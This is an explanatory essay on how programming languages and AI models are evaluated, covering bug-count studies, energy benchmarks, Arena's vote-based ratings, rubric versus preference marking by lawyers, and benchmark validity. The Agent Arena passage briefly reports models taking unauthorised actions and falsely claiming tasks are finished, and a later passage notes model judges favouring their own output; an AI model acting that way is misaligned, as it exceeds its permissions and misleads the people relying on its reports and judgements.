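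Developers' wording also affects how accurately a keyword search identifies bug fixes. In one collection of PHP examples, 80% of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes. In another project, developers wrote that they had "closed" issues rather than "fixed" them, so the search missed many of their bugs.

Many bugs also have nothing to do with the language, such as connecting a program to the wrong network port. In two projects that Berger and colleagues examined, only 5% of the bugs were related to the language. If that were typical, a language that prevented every such bug would reduce the total by 5%, and a gap as large as the 26% first reported for C++ would have to come mostly from something else. Two projects are too few to show that 5% is typical, but they suggest that counting all bugs is a poor way to measure a language's effect.

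### A ranking that depends on the project

In *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021) fitted a better model to the original data, without correcting its errors. A Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and the probability of each value. Their preferred model gives every project its own baseline level of bugs and allows the effects of size, age and activity to vary by language. It predicted unseen data much better than a model like the original one.

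They used it to simulate projects that were identical except for language. The order of the languages depended on the kind of project. C++ was the most or second most bug-prone language in all but the largest projects, where it did better than most. Erlang had fewer bugs than Go in the largest projects and more in smaller ones. TypeScript went from best to worst, which they rightly took as a sign of bad data. The ranges for different languages overlapped so much that the researchers saw no justification for a single ranking.

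The choice of statistical model could even reverse the order of two languages. In the original study, C had more bug fixes than average and C# was close to average. When Furia and colleagues simulated projects like those in the data, C# consistently had more bugs than C.

The model can still make predictions for a particular project. For a team of 30 developers working for two years, each making one commit and adding ten lines a day, it predicts fewer bugs in Ruby than in Python. But this prediction relies on the faulty labels. It also compares projects whose developers chose Ruby with projects whose developers chose Python, so it may not hold for a team of Python programmers who switch to Ruby.

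### Prediction and cause

*Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (Furia, Torkar and Feldt, 2023) examined experienced entrants who used C++, Java or Python in seven years of Google's Code Jam, a programming contest in which entrants chose their own language. An ordinary statistical model linked Python to better results than average and Java to worse ones, with no consistent pattern for C++.

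They then drew a diagram of how the factors could influence each other, and used it to decide which ones the model should hold fixed. The findings were nearly the opposite. C++ was now associated with better results and Python with worse ones, while Java showed no consistent pattern.

The ordinary model was clearly better at predicting results, but it could still be misleading about the effect of language. An entrant's language may indicate what kind of programmer they are, which helps predict the winner but doesn't show how the same person would have done in another language. The causal model's answer is only as reliable as its diagram. In both models, language mattered much less than other factors, such as the entrant's skill.

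### Experiments with programmers

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by giving people the same task. Lutz Prechelt did something close to this in *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000), which compares 80 programs that turn telephone numbers into words. People using Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl finished in no more than half the time taken by those using C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. But differences between languages tended to be smaller than differences between programmers using the same language. Prechelt also didn't assign the languages at random. Students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs, while volunteers from the internet wrote the others and reported their own working times.

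Stefan Hanenberg removed the effect of earlier experience by inventing a language and making two versions of it, one with static typing and one without. In his 2010 experiment, 49 people each spent about 27 hours writing a program that analyses text. Static typing did not make them faster overall. In a later experiment, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 33 people code to maintain. Static types helped them use unfamiliar, undocumented code and fix type errors, but did not help them fix errors in the program's logic. These findings are compatible, since type labels take time to write but may save time when somebody else has to work out what the code does.

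*An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax* (2013), by Andreas Stefik and Susanna Siebert, tested how easy languages are to learn by comparing them with a "placebo" language called Randomo, some of whose keywords were random symbols. Beginners using Python, Ruby or Quorum were significantly more accurate than those using Randomo, but beginners using Java or Perl were not. Stefik had designed Quorum, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the test. The test also covers only the first hours of learning, while a payments team will use its language for years.

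Researchers can also compare existing solutions to the same task, as an earlier study described by Furia and colleagues did with Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to small problems in many languages. The study measured differences with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread. Of 28 pairs of languages, 14 differed strongly in program length (*d* above 0.7). When the researchers counted programs that crashed, no pair differed strongly and only five differed moderately. Program length is easy to count and means much the same thing in any project. Reliability is harder to define, and crashes in short examples capture little of it.

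### Speed and energy

Measuring speed and energy use ought to be easier than studying programmers, because machines vary less than people. Pereira, Couto and colleagues (2017), in *Energy Efficiency across Programming Languages*, compared 27 languages using programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a website where volunteers submit solutions to small problems, such as drawing a fractal. For each of ten problems, they took the fastest program in each language, ran it ten times on one desktop computer, and recorded running time and energy use. The table shows some of the averages, with C set to 1.

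| Language | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rust | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| C++ | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| Java | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| JavaScript | 4.45 | 6.52 |
| TypeScript | 21.50 | 46.20 |
| Python | 75.88 | 71.90 |

Speakers at industry conferences quoted these figures as a reason to use Rust, and one said that Python could use 75 times as much energy. But *It's Not Easy Being Green* (van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) points out that some of the figures make little sense. TypeScript is JavaScript with optional labels for types. Any valid JavaScript program is also a valid TypeScript program, and the same software runs both, so TypeScript should not be seven times slower than JavaScript.

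The difference between JavaScript and TypeScript came from how the programs were written. A modern processor has several cores, which can work at the same time. When van Kempen and colleagues ran the programs for drawing a fractal, the JavaScript one used 28 cores on average, while the TypeScript one used a single core and took 21 times as long. When they ran the JavaScript programs as TypeScript, after small edits to four of them, the difference between the languages disappeared.

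The gap between C and C++ had a different cause. Nearly all of it came from one problem, searching text for patterns, where the C program used a fast library (ready-made code) and the C++ program used a slow one. The Computer Language Benchmarks Game's *Energy Efficiency of Programming Languages* notes that C++ takes 1.56 times as long as C by the mean, but only 1.03 times as long by the median, which a single extreme result barely affects. Using the median would have prevented years of complaints about C++. Volunteers later contributed a faster C++ program, and the anomaly did not appear in a later study.

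Energy is power multiplied by time, so a language could use more energy either because its programs run longer or because they draw more power. To separate the two, van Kempen and colleagues limited every program to one core and fixed the processor's speed. Power was then 189.8 watts in every language, give or take half a watt, so a program that took twice as long used twice as much energy, whatever language it was in.

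Using more cores raises power, but not by much. On the test machine, the processors drew about 246 watts with one core busy and about 31 watts more for each doubling of the number of cores. Going from one core to two therefore raises power by 13%, and saves energy if the program runs more than 13% faster. A language whose programs used a different number of cores from the others could therefore be faster but use more energy, or be slower but use less.

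According to the Benchmarks Game, this work shows that the choice of language has no effect on energy beyond its effect on running time, which can differ enormously. Some people have read it as showing no effect at all. If a service spends most of its time on calculations in slow Python code, rewriting it in Rust should reduce energy use and running time by about the same proportion, so a team that has measured one doesn't need a separate ranking for the other.

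A language's speed also depends on which software runs it. In the tests by van Kempen and colleagues, a program called LuaJIT ran Lua code five times as fast as the standard Lua software. Java's first run of the fractal program took 2.7 times as long as the average over 15 runs, because Java optimizes the most frequently used parts of a program while it runs. That delay matters for a tool that runs for a second but hardly matters for a payments service that runs for months. Libraries can reverse the ranking. Python multiplied two large tables of numbers 84 times as fast as a simple C++ program because it used a library that experts had written in faster languages.

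The programs in the Benchmarks Game are also short, at 22 to 287 lines. Some do little except reserve memory or rearrange text, which makes them a poor guide for scientific computing. *HPC Benchmark Game* (Lübke, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead compares languages on applications from that field. A payments service may spend much of its time waiting for a database or a bank to reply, and a faster language doesn't shorten that wait.

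### What popularity indexes count

A team that finds these results inconclusive may choose a language by its popularity. The best-known popularity ranking is the TIOBE index, which a Dutch software company publishes every month. It counts the results that search engines return for phrases such as "Python programming". A language can therefore rise in the index because more people write about it, including beginners looking for help and people complaining. TIOBE warns that its index does not show which language is best or which has had the most code written in it. The PYPL index counts searches for tutorials, so it comes closer to measuring how many people are learning a language. The website Stack Overflow asks developers which languages they use and which they want to keep using, but its survey covers only those who choose to answer.

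Popularity does matter to the payments team, because a common language is easier to hire for and probably already has the libraries they need. But people choose popular languages for the same reasons, so a language can stay ahead long after a better one appears. Choosing projects to study by their GitHub stars has a similar weakness. It brought in the bitcoin copies and the collection of PHP examples, which had many stars but were poor evidence of ordinary work in those languages.

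### Narrower questions

The clearest recent evidence concerns memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone. They can occur in C and C++, and attackers often exploit them. Rust's compiler, the tool that prepares code to run, rejects most of them in advance, except in sections that the programmer has marked as unsafe. Google began writing new parts of its Android phone system in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Its *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code.

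This evidence is also observational, and it comes from a company that had already committed to Rust. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws, and the engineers who volunteered to learn Rust may be unusually careful. But these confounds would have to be enormous to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. People also know how Rust prevents these errors, whereas nobody has a good explanation of why Ruby projects should have fewer bugs. Google reports that its engineers undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. This is weaker evidence, because differences between engineers or tasks could explain a gap of that size.

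AI agents that write code may change which properties of a language matter. A beginner's trouble with symbols is irrelevant to a model trained on millions of programs, but a tool that catches mistakes automatically can help a model as much as it helps a person. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, tested models writing TypeScript and found that about 94% of the errors that stopped the code from compiling were type errors. Preventing the models from writing code that broke the type rules cut compilation failures by more than half, and more of the programs worked. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026. The study also compared two ways of generating TypeScript, so it can't show that agents work better in TypeScript than in Python.

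Furia and colleagues suggest that researchers could give up some generality and study projects that are as alike as possible. The payments team can do the same on a small scale by having the same engineers or the same AI agent build one part of the service in both Rust and Python, varying which language comes first because the second attempt is easier. It could then test both versions with realistic traffic and ask a colleague who wrote neither to change something in each. Four engineers would be too few to detect a 10% difference in working time, but the team would notice if one version failed under load or took three times as long to build.

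## Turning opinions of AI output into scores

A payments team can test whether a program fails under load, but a firm choosing an AI model to answer customers' letters has no such test. Two accurate replies can differ in how helpful they are, so somebody has to read and judge them. A benchmark combines many of these judgments into a score. Its builders can ask people which of two answers they prefer, or ask experts to mark each answer against a rubric. They can also have another AI model, known as a model judge, do either job.

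### From votes to ratings

The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or calls it a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the site in 2024, when it had about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) main text leaderboard covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes.

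The simplest score would be the share of votes a model wins, but a model that had met only weak opponents would then look too good. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength, *β*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β*_A − *β*_B))

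LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, explains how to find the strengths. A standard technique called logistic regression picks the values under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. Only the differences matter, so the operators can choose convenient units. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings, the formula becomes:

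P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A leads B by 70 points, A should win about 60% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−70/400)) is about 0.60. If B also leads C by 70 points, A leads C by 140 and should win about 69% of the time, even if no visitor has ever compared the two. Predicting untested matchups is useful because 427 models make nearly 91,000 possible pairs. But this method assumes that the models can be ranked in a single order. If most visitors preferred C to A, as in the cycle of programming languages, no set of ratings could fit all three results.

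In November 2026 the top model, a version of Google's Gemini 4, had 1,527 points, the second had 1,520 and the tenth had 1,501. By the formula above, visitors would prefer the first model to the second about 51% of the time, and to the tenth about 54%. If a firm replaced the tenth model with the first, perhaps few of its customers would notice.

### Two ways to get 60%

Suppose 60 of every 100 visitors always prefer A and the other 40 always prefer B. A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points. A's vote share and lead would be the same if every visitor instead picked A six times out of ten.

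The firm could tell the two cases apart by having each visitor compare the models twice. The two votes would always match in the first case, but only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the second. In the first case the firm could offer B to the 40% who prefer it, as it could with customers split over short and long replies. In the second case no group of customers needs a different model, but B might work better for some kinds of letter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a method that ranks models separately for each prompt, which would help in the second case but not the first.

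*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) instead records which judge made each comparison. Several experienced attorneys compare answers to the same legal tasks, so researchers can build a separate leaderboard for each attorney. Guha argues that legal experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better, which would make some of their disagreements faultless. Averaging across attorneys would hide those disagreements.

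A vote also leaves out how much better the preferred answer was, and why. A visitor who finds one answer slightly friendlier has the same influence as one who notices that the other answer recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. Votes do preserve the overall reaction of someone who wanted an answer to the question, including any part they couldn't put into words.

### Correcting for length and formatting

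Some of that reaction may be to how an answer looks. In 2024 LMSYS tried to separate style from substance by adding length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model as features. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and attributes the remaining strength to the AI model.

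Length had about eight times as much influence as lists, the next most important feature. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are from 2024, but the order of any leaderboard could depend on whether it includes such a correction.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational. A longer answer may be more useful because it includes an explanation, and the correction can remove credit for that. Whether formatting counts as a bias depends on the purpose. A firm whose customers find lists easier to follow has a reason to prefer the uncorrected rating. Arena later found that style had different effects on answers that used web search, and in August 2025 it stopped applying the correction to its web search leaderboard.

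Other biases came from the way Arena collected votes. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Choosing the best of many private scores

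The strongest criticism of Arena concerned developers rather than voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

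Choosing the highest score among several versions of a model exaggerates the model's quality, even if the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. If ten identical versions each have a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest score will be about 16 points too high on average. For comparison, 15 points separated first place from third in the November 2026 table.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between noisy scores benefits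 from the noise.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures from simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in after release.

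New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version Arena's visitors like best. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it benefits others only if what pleases Arena's visitors also helps them, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that this will stay true. The software developer Simon Willison also objected that hiding the other versions' scores leaves the public knowing less about how well each company builds models.

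Singh and colleagues also argued that large companies received far more of the site's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% between them. The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of examples. When they increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result didn't show that a model's rating on the live site would rise as much. It also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

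Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own product. One of their disputes was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, not 8.8%, the figure it attributed to the study. The study's figure of about 9% covered only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%.

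Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit how many versions a developer could test. Since September 2025, Arena has instead taken the milder step of marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). Some of the companies whose AI models Arena ranks are also its customers. This gives outsiders a stronger reason to want the private scores published, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

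Votes on single answers also became less informative as people began asking models to carry out long tasks. In June 2026 the company launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is finished.

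These signals need as much interpretation as votes. Agent Arena's "steerability" score originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. The score counted real behaviour but had poor construct validity, because a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score, while one that got things right the first time received no credit. Arena changed the definition in September 2026 to count every turn it could assess.

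### Marking by rubric

Unlike a vote, a rubric records the reasons for a score, so anyone can check where a model lost points. For a reply to a customer, it might award three points for giving the correct refund deadline and two for explaining how to apply, and deduct four for inventing a policy. A marker adds up the points, and the published score is usually the share of the available points that a model earned across all the tasks.

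A rubric gives no credit for anything its author didn't foresee, such as the way a reply calms an angry customer. It also has to suit the task. *PLAWBENCH* (2026), a test of legal work, has about 12,500 criteria for 850 questions, or about 15 for each. An AI model can write a rubric from the question alone, but *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method doesn't check whether a plausible rubric is useful.

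### Lawyers use both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with preferences by having the same group of lawyers use both. The 30 tasks came from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and legal experts had written the rubrics. The tasks included drafting questions for a client interview and revising a contract clause.

To know which answers were better without relying on either method, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either marked one answer from each level against the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores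 and 1,530 preferences.

| Result | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead in a single comparison | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | .91 | .15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap between 66.9% and .91 comes from pooling. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people vote independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. A benchmark can therefore produce a very reliable order even if each judge is not much better than a coin toss. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because all the markers on a task used the same list. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, the two answers received the same number of points. Dawes's sums worked well because the experts had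 chosen criteria that separated good cases from bad ones, and many of the rubrics' criteria did not.

Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time. We would expect about this much agreement if every lawyer independently chose the higher level two times out of three, or if two-thirds of the lawyers always chose the higher level and the rest always chose the lower one. The figure is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an Arena rating. Even for the same level, the two lawyers usually saw different answers, which would lower their agreement.

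Rubric scores showed moderate agreement, with a reliability of .44, on the 206 occasions when more than one lawyer marked the same answer. Only three pairs of answers were compared by more than one lawyer, which is too few to show whether rubric scoring or comparison is more reliable.

### How much of the preference was for length

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so lawyers who simply preferred longer answers would have seemed to recognise quality.

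Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this by having the model rewrite the weaker answer in 300 of the pairs to be longer, while keeping the excellent answer unchanged. They then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

To estimate the effect of length, the researchers assumed that the excellent answer gained as much from being longer as it later lost from being shorter. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, then 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7. This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time.

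That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Some of the preference for length may also be justified, because a longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance as they got longer. But the study's main result is much weaker evidence for preferences than the table suggests.

Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice preferred the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The difference could be chance, since there were only seven lawyers in the first group and three in the second. It is also possible that senior lawyers did not want what the researchers had asked the model to produce as "excellent".

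The rubrics may have done badly for a similar reason, since they were not written to detect the six qualities the researchers varied. Different rubrics might have done better. Even these can show that an answer omitted a filing deadline, whereas a preference shows only which answer the lawyer liked more.

### Model judges

Expert marking is slow. *PLAWBENCH* tested ten models on 850 questions, and marking the answers would take about 670 hours at the pace of the JudgmentBench lawyers. *PLAWBENCH* used a model judge instead. A model judge receives the question, one or two answers and a set of instructions, and returns a score or a choice. Some judges first divide the answer into parts. The one in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) assesses a legal answer as separate points of information, which its developers believe is closer to how lawyers work.

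Yang, Chen and colleagues gave the lawyers' tasks to two model judges from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. For each task, they compared the judge's order of the three levels with the lawyers' order. The average rank correlations were modest:

| Judge | Comparing pairs | Marking by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .38 | .20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .61 | .24 |

With only three levels to put in order, one swap changes a task's correlation a great deal, so these averages are rough. Still, the smaller model surprisingly agreed more closely with the lawyers, perhaps because it preferred the same surface features. The researchers tried to predict each judge's choices from features such as length, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. If shared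 preferences are the explanation, high agreement with experts may partly mean that a judge shares their biases.

GPT-5.4 also had trouble applying the rubrics, scoring the higher-level answer above the lower-level one only 42.7% of the time (counting ties as half), which is worse than chance. The better answers earned more points for what they included but lost them through deductions for faults such as irrelevant material. Removing the deductions improved the model's results substantially but made little difference to the lawyers'. The lawyers and the model had the same written criteria, so a rubric evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

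*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) mentions two further biases. A judge's choice can depend on the order of the answers, and judges can favour their own output. Order effects are easy to check by swapping the answers and asking again, but checking for self-preference requires a comparison with other judges. Suppose experts like models A and B equally, but A, acting as judge, chooses its own answers 62% of the time. If an unrelated model also chooses A's answers 62% of the time, A is probably not favouring itself, and the two judges may have different preferences from the experts. If the unrelated model chooses them 50% of the time, self-preference is a better explanation.

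Such biases are harder to detect in creative writing and design. A lawyer can check whether the extra page of a memo covers a real exception, but there is no similar way to check whether an extra page improves a story. A model judge that favors its own style of prose may also favor stories by other models trained on similar text. Human judges disagree about fiction too, so a model judge isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with one editor. A more informative test would measure how often several editors agree with each other and whether the model agrees with them about as often.

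Arena still uses votes to rank images, videos and web pages. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on a video. They know what they wanted but may know little about film.

A model judge can follow the same marking instructions as experts, and it can mark thousands of answers without tiring and at a much lower cost. How well its scores reflect expert judgement depends on how closely it agrees with experts on that kind of work. A firm could measure this by comparing the model's scores with its staff's on 100 replies before having the model mark the remaining thousands.

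### Reweighting old questions to match preferences

Many benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, which are easy to mark but may have little to do with which model people like. Gutierrez and colleagues try to avoid judging new answers by adjusting the weight of each question until the ranking of models matches a ranking by preference.

The method uses the same mathematics as Arena's ratings, except that a model's strength is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. If people prefer model *i* to model *j*, and their weighted scores are *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ, the method adds a penalty of log(1 + *e*^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)). The penalty is small when *i* is well ahead and grows as *i* falls behind *j*. A computer then searches for the weights that give the smallest total penalty.

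The researchers used results from more than 4,300 models on about 21,000 questions. They learned the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tested them on larger ones. The table shows the rank correlation between each of three scoring methods and two target rankings for helpfulness.

| Scoring method | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
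| All questions combined without reweighting | .33 | .05 |
| Best single task | .50 | .27 |
| Learned weights | .71 | .39 |

Choosing one relevant task therefore helped more than combining them all, and learned weights helped further. The weights worked much less well for the second target, which had almost no relation to the original scores, because reweighting can only use information that the questions already contain.

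The target scores came from reward models rather than votes. These are AI models trained to predict preferences, and the researchers used them to score each model's answers to a separate set of prompts. The results show that the weights can reproduce those predictions, but real users might disagree with them. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. In some cases 20 models would have been enough, but the researchers could identify the right 20 only after seeing the results.

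A question can get a large weight without testing helpfulness. A geometry question might get one because the companies whose models solve it also train them to write friendly replies. The weighted score would then predict preferences among similar models, but a developer could raise it by teaching a model geometry, without making customers like its letters any better.

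## Whether benchmark scores agree with expert judgement of AI models

A firm that wants a model to draft letters will want to know whether the models that lead on benchmarks are also the ones that experts judge better at real work. To find out, researchers have to give the models real tasks, ask experts to mark the results, and compare the experts' ranking with the benchmark ranking. This is slow and expensive, so few have tried it. Researchers have more often examined how benchmark builders justify their tests.

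### How builders justify their benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a standard set of questions about how each benchmark worked and what its builders claimed for it.

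| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it is meant to measure | 78% |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer | 81% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Comes with some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares AI models with people | 32% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16% |

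Almost half of the definitions were of qualities whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". Many benchmark builders also reused material written for another purpose. The AIME, for example, is an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on those problems wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

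A benchmark can be valid even if its builders never show that it is, so these figures don't show how many benchmarks fail. The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers predate most of the long, agent-style tests of 2026, but newer benchmarks have problems too. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published verdicts on four benchmarks, rating one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

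### One ability or many

If single benchmarks are unreliable, combining many of them might cancel out their separate faults. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain people's scores on many tests in terms of a few hidden abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a problem with applying this method to AI.

Kearns found that the hidden "capabilities" in standard factor models often stand in for a language model's size, measured by its number of parameters. Something similar would happen if a school gave ten tests to pupils aged six to sixteen. The older pupils would do better on nearly all of them, and a statistician who didn't know their ages would find one powerful hidden ability that was mostly age. A rival approach from computer science uses size and similar trends to predict scores, but it treats every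 score as exact, so it also fits the errors in particular benchmarks.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where an AI model's size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined approach fitted the scores better than ordinary factor models and no longer produced the one dominant factor. It also predicted scores on tests that Kearns had left out better than the computer science approach did.

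This result is a reason not to read too much into agreement between benchmarks, because large models may do well on both a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test even if neither measures what its name suggests. A firm may not mind if the best model is best because of its size. Researchers can't easily correct for model size when comparing the leading commercial models, because their developers usually keep the number of parameters secret.

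### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI does compress many benchmarks into one number, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three quantities:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the rival model. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* whose predicted scores best match all the recorded scores.

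This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A gets 82% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 18% on a hard one. If other models took both, their results show how much harder the second is. If the benchmarks have difficulties of 1.5 and 3, and *α* is 3 for both, A's capability is 2 and B's is 2.5, so B would be expected to get 95% on the easy benchmark. Comparisons in the original data depended heavily on such overlaps, because there were only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

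The index's units are a convention. Its scale gives 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to a version of GPT-5 from 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ because the size of the gaps between scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

The formula also predicts that every benchmark will put the models in the same order, apart from chance, because a higher *C* always means a higher expected score. Real benchmarks don't quite do this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

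Epoch therefore also publishes versions of the index for particular subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch generally keeps the difficulties and slopes from the main index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores for two leading models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

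A software team that chose by the overall score would have picked the model with the lower software score. Both gaps are small, since two points is a tenth of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The scores also change as Epoch adds results, and by 23 October the same two models scored 169 and 166.

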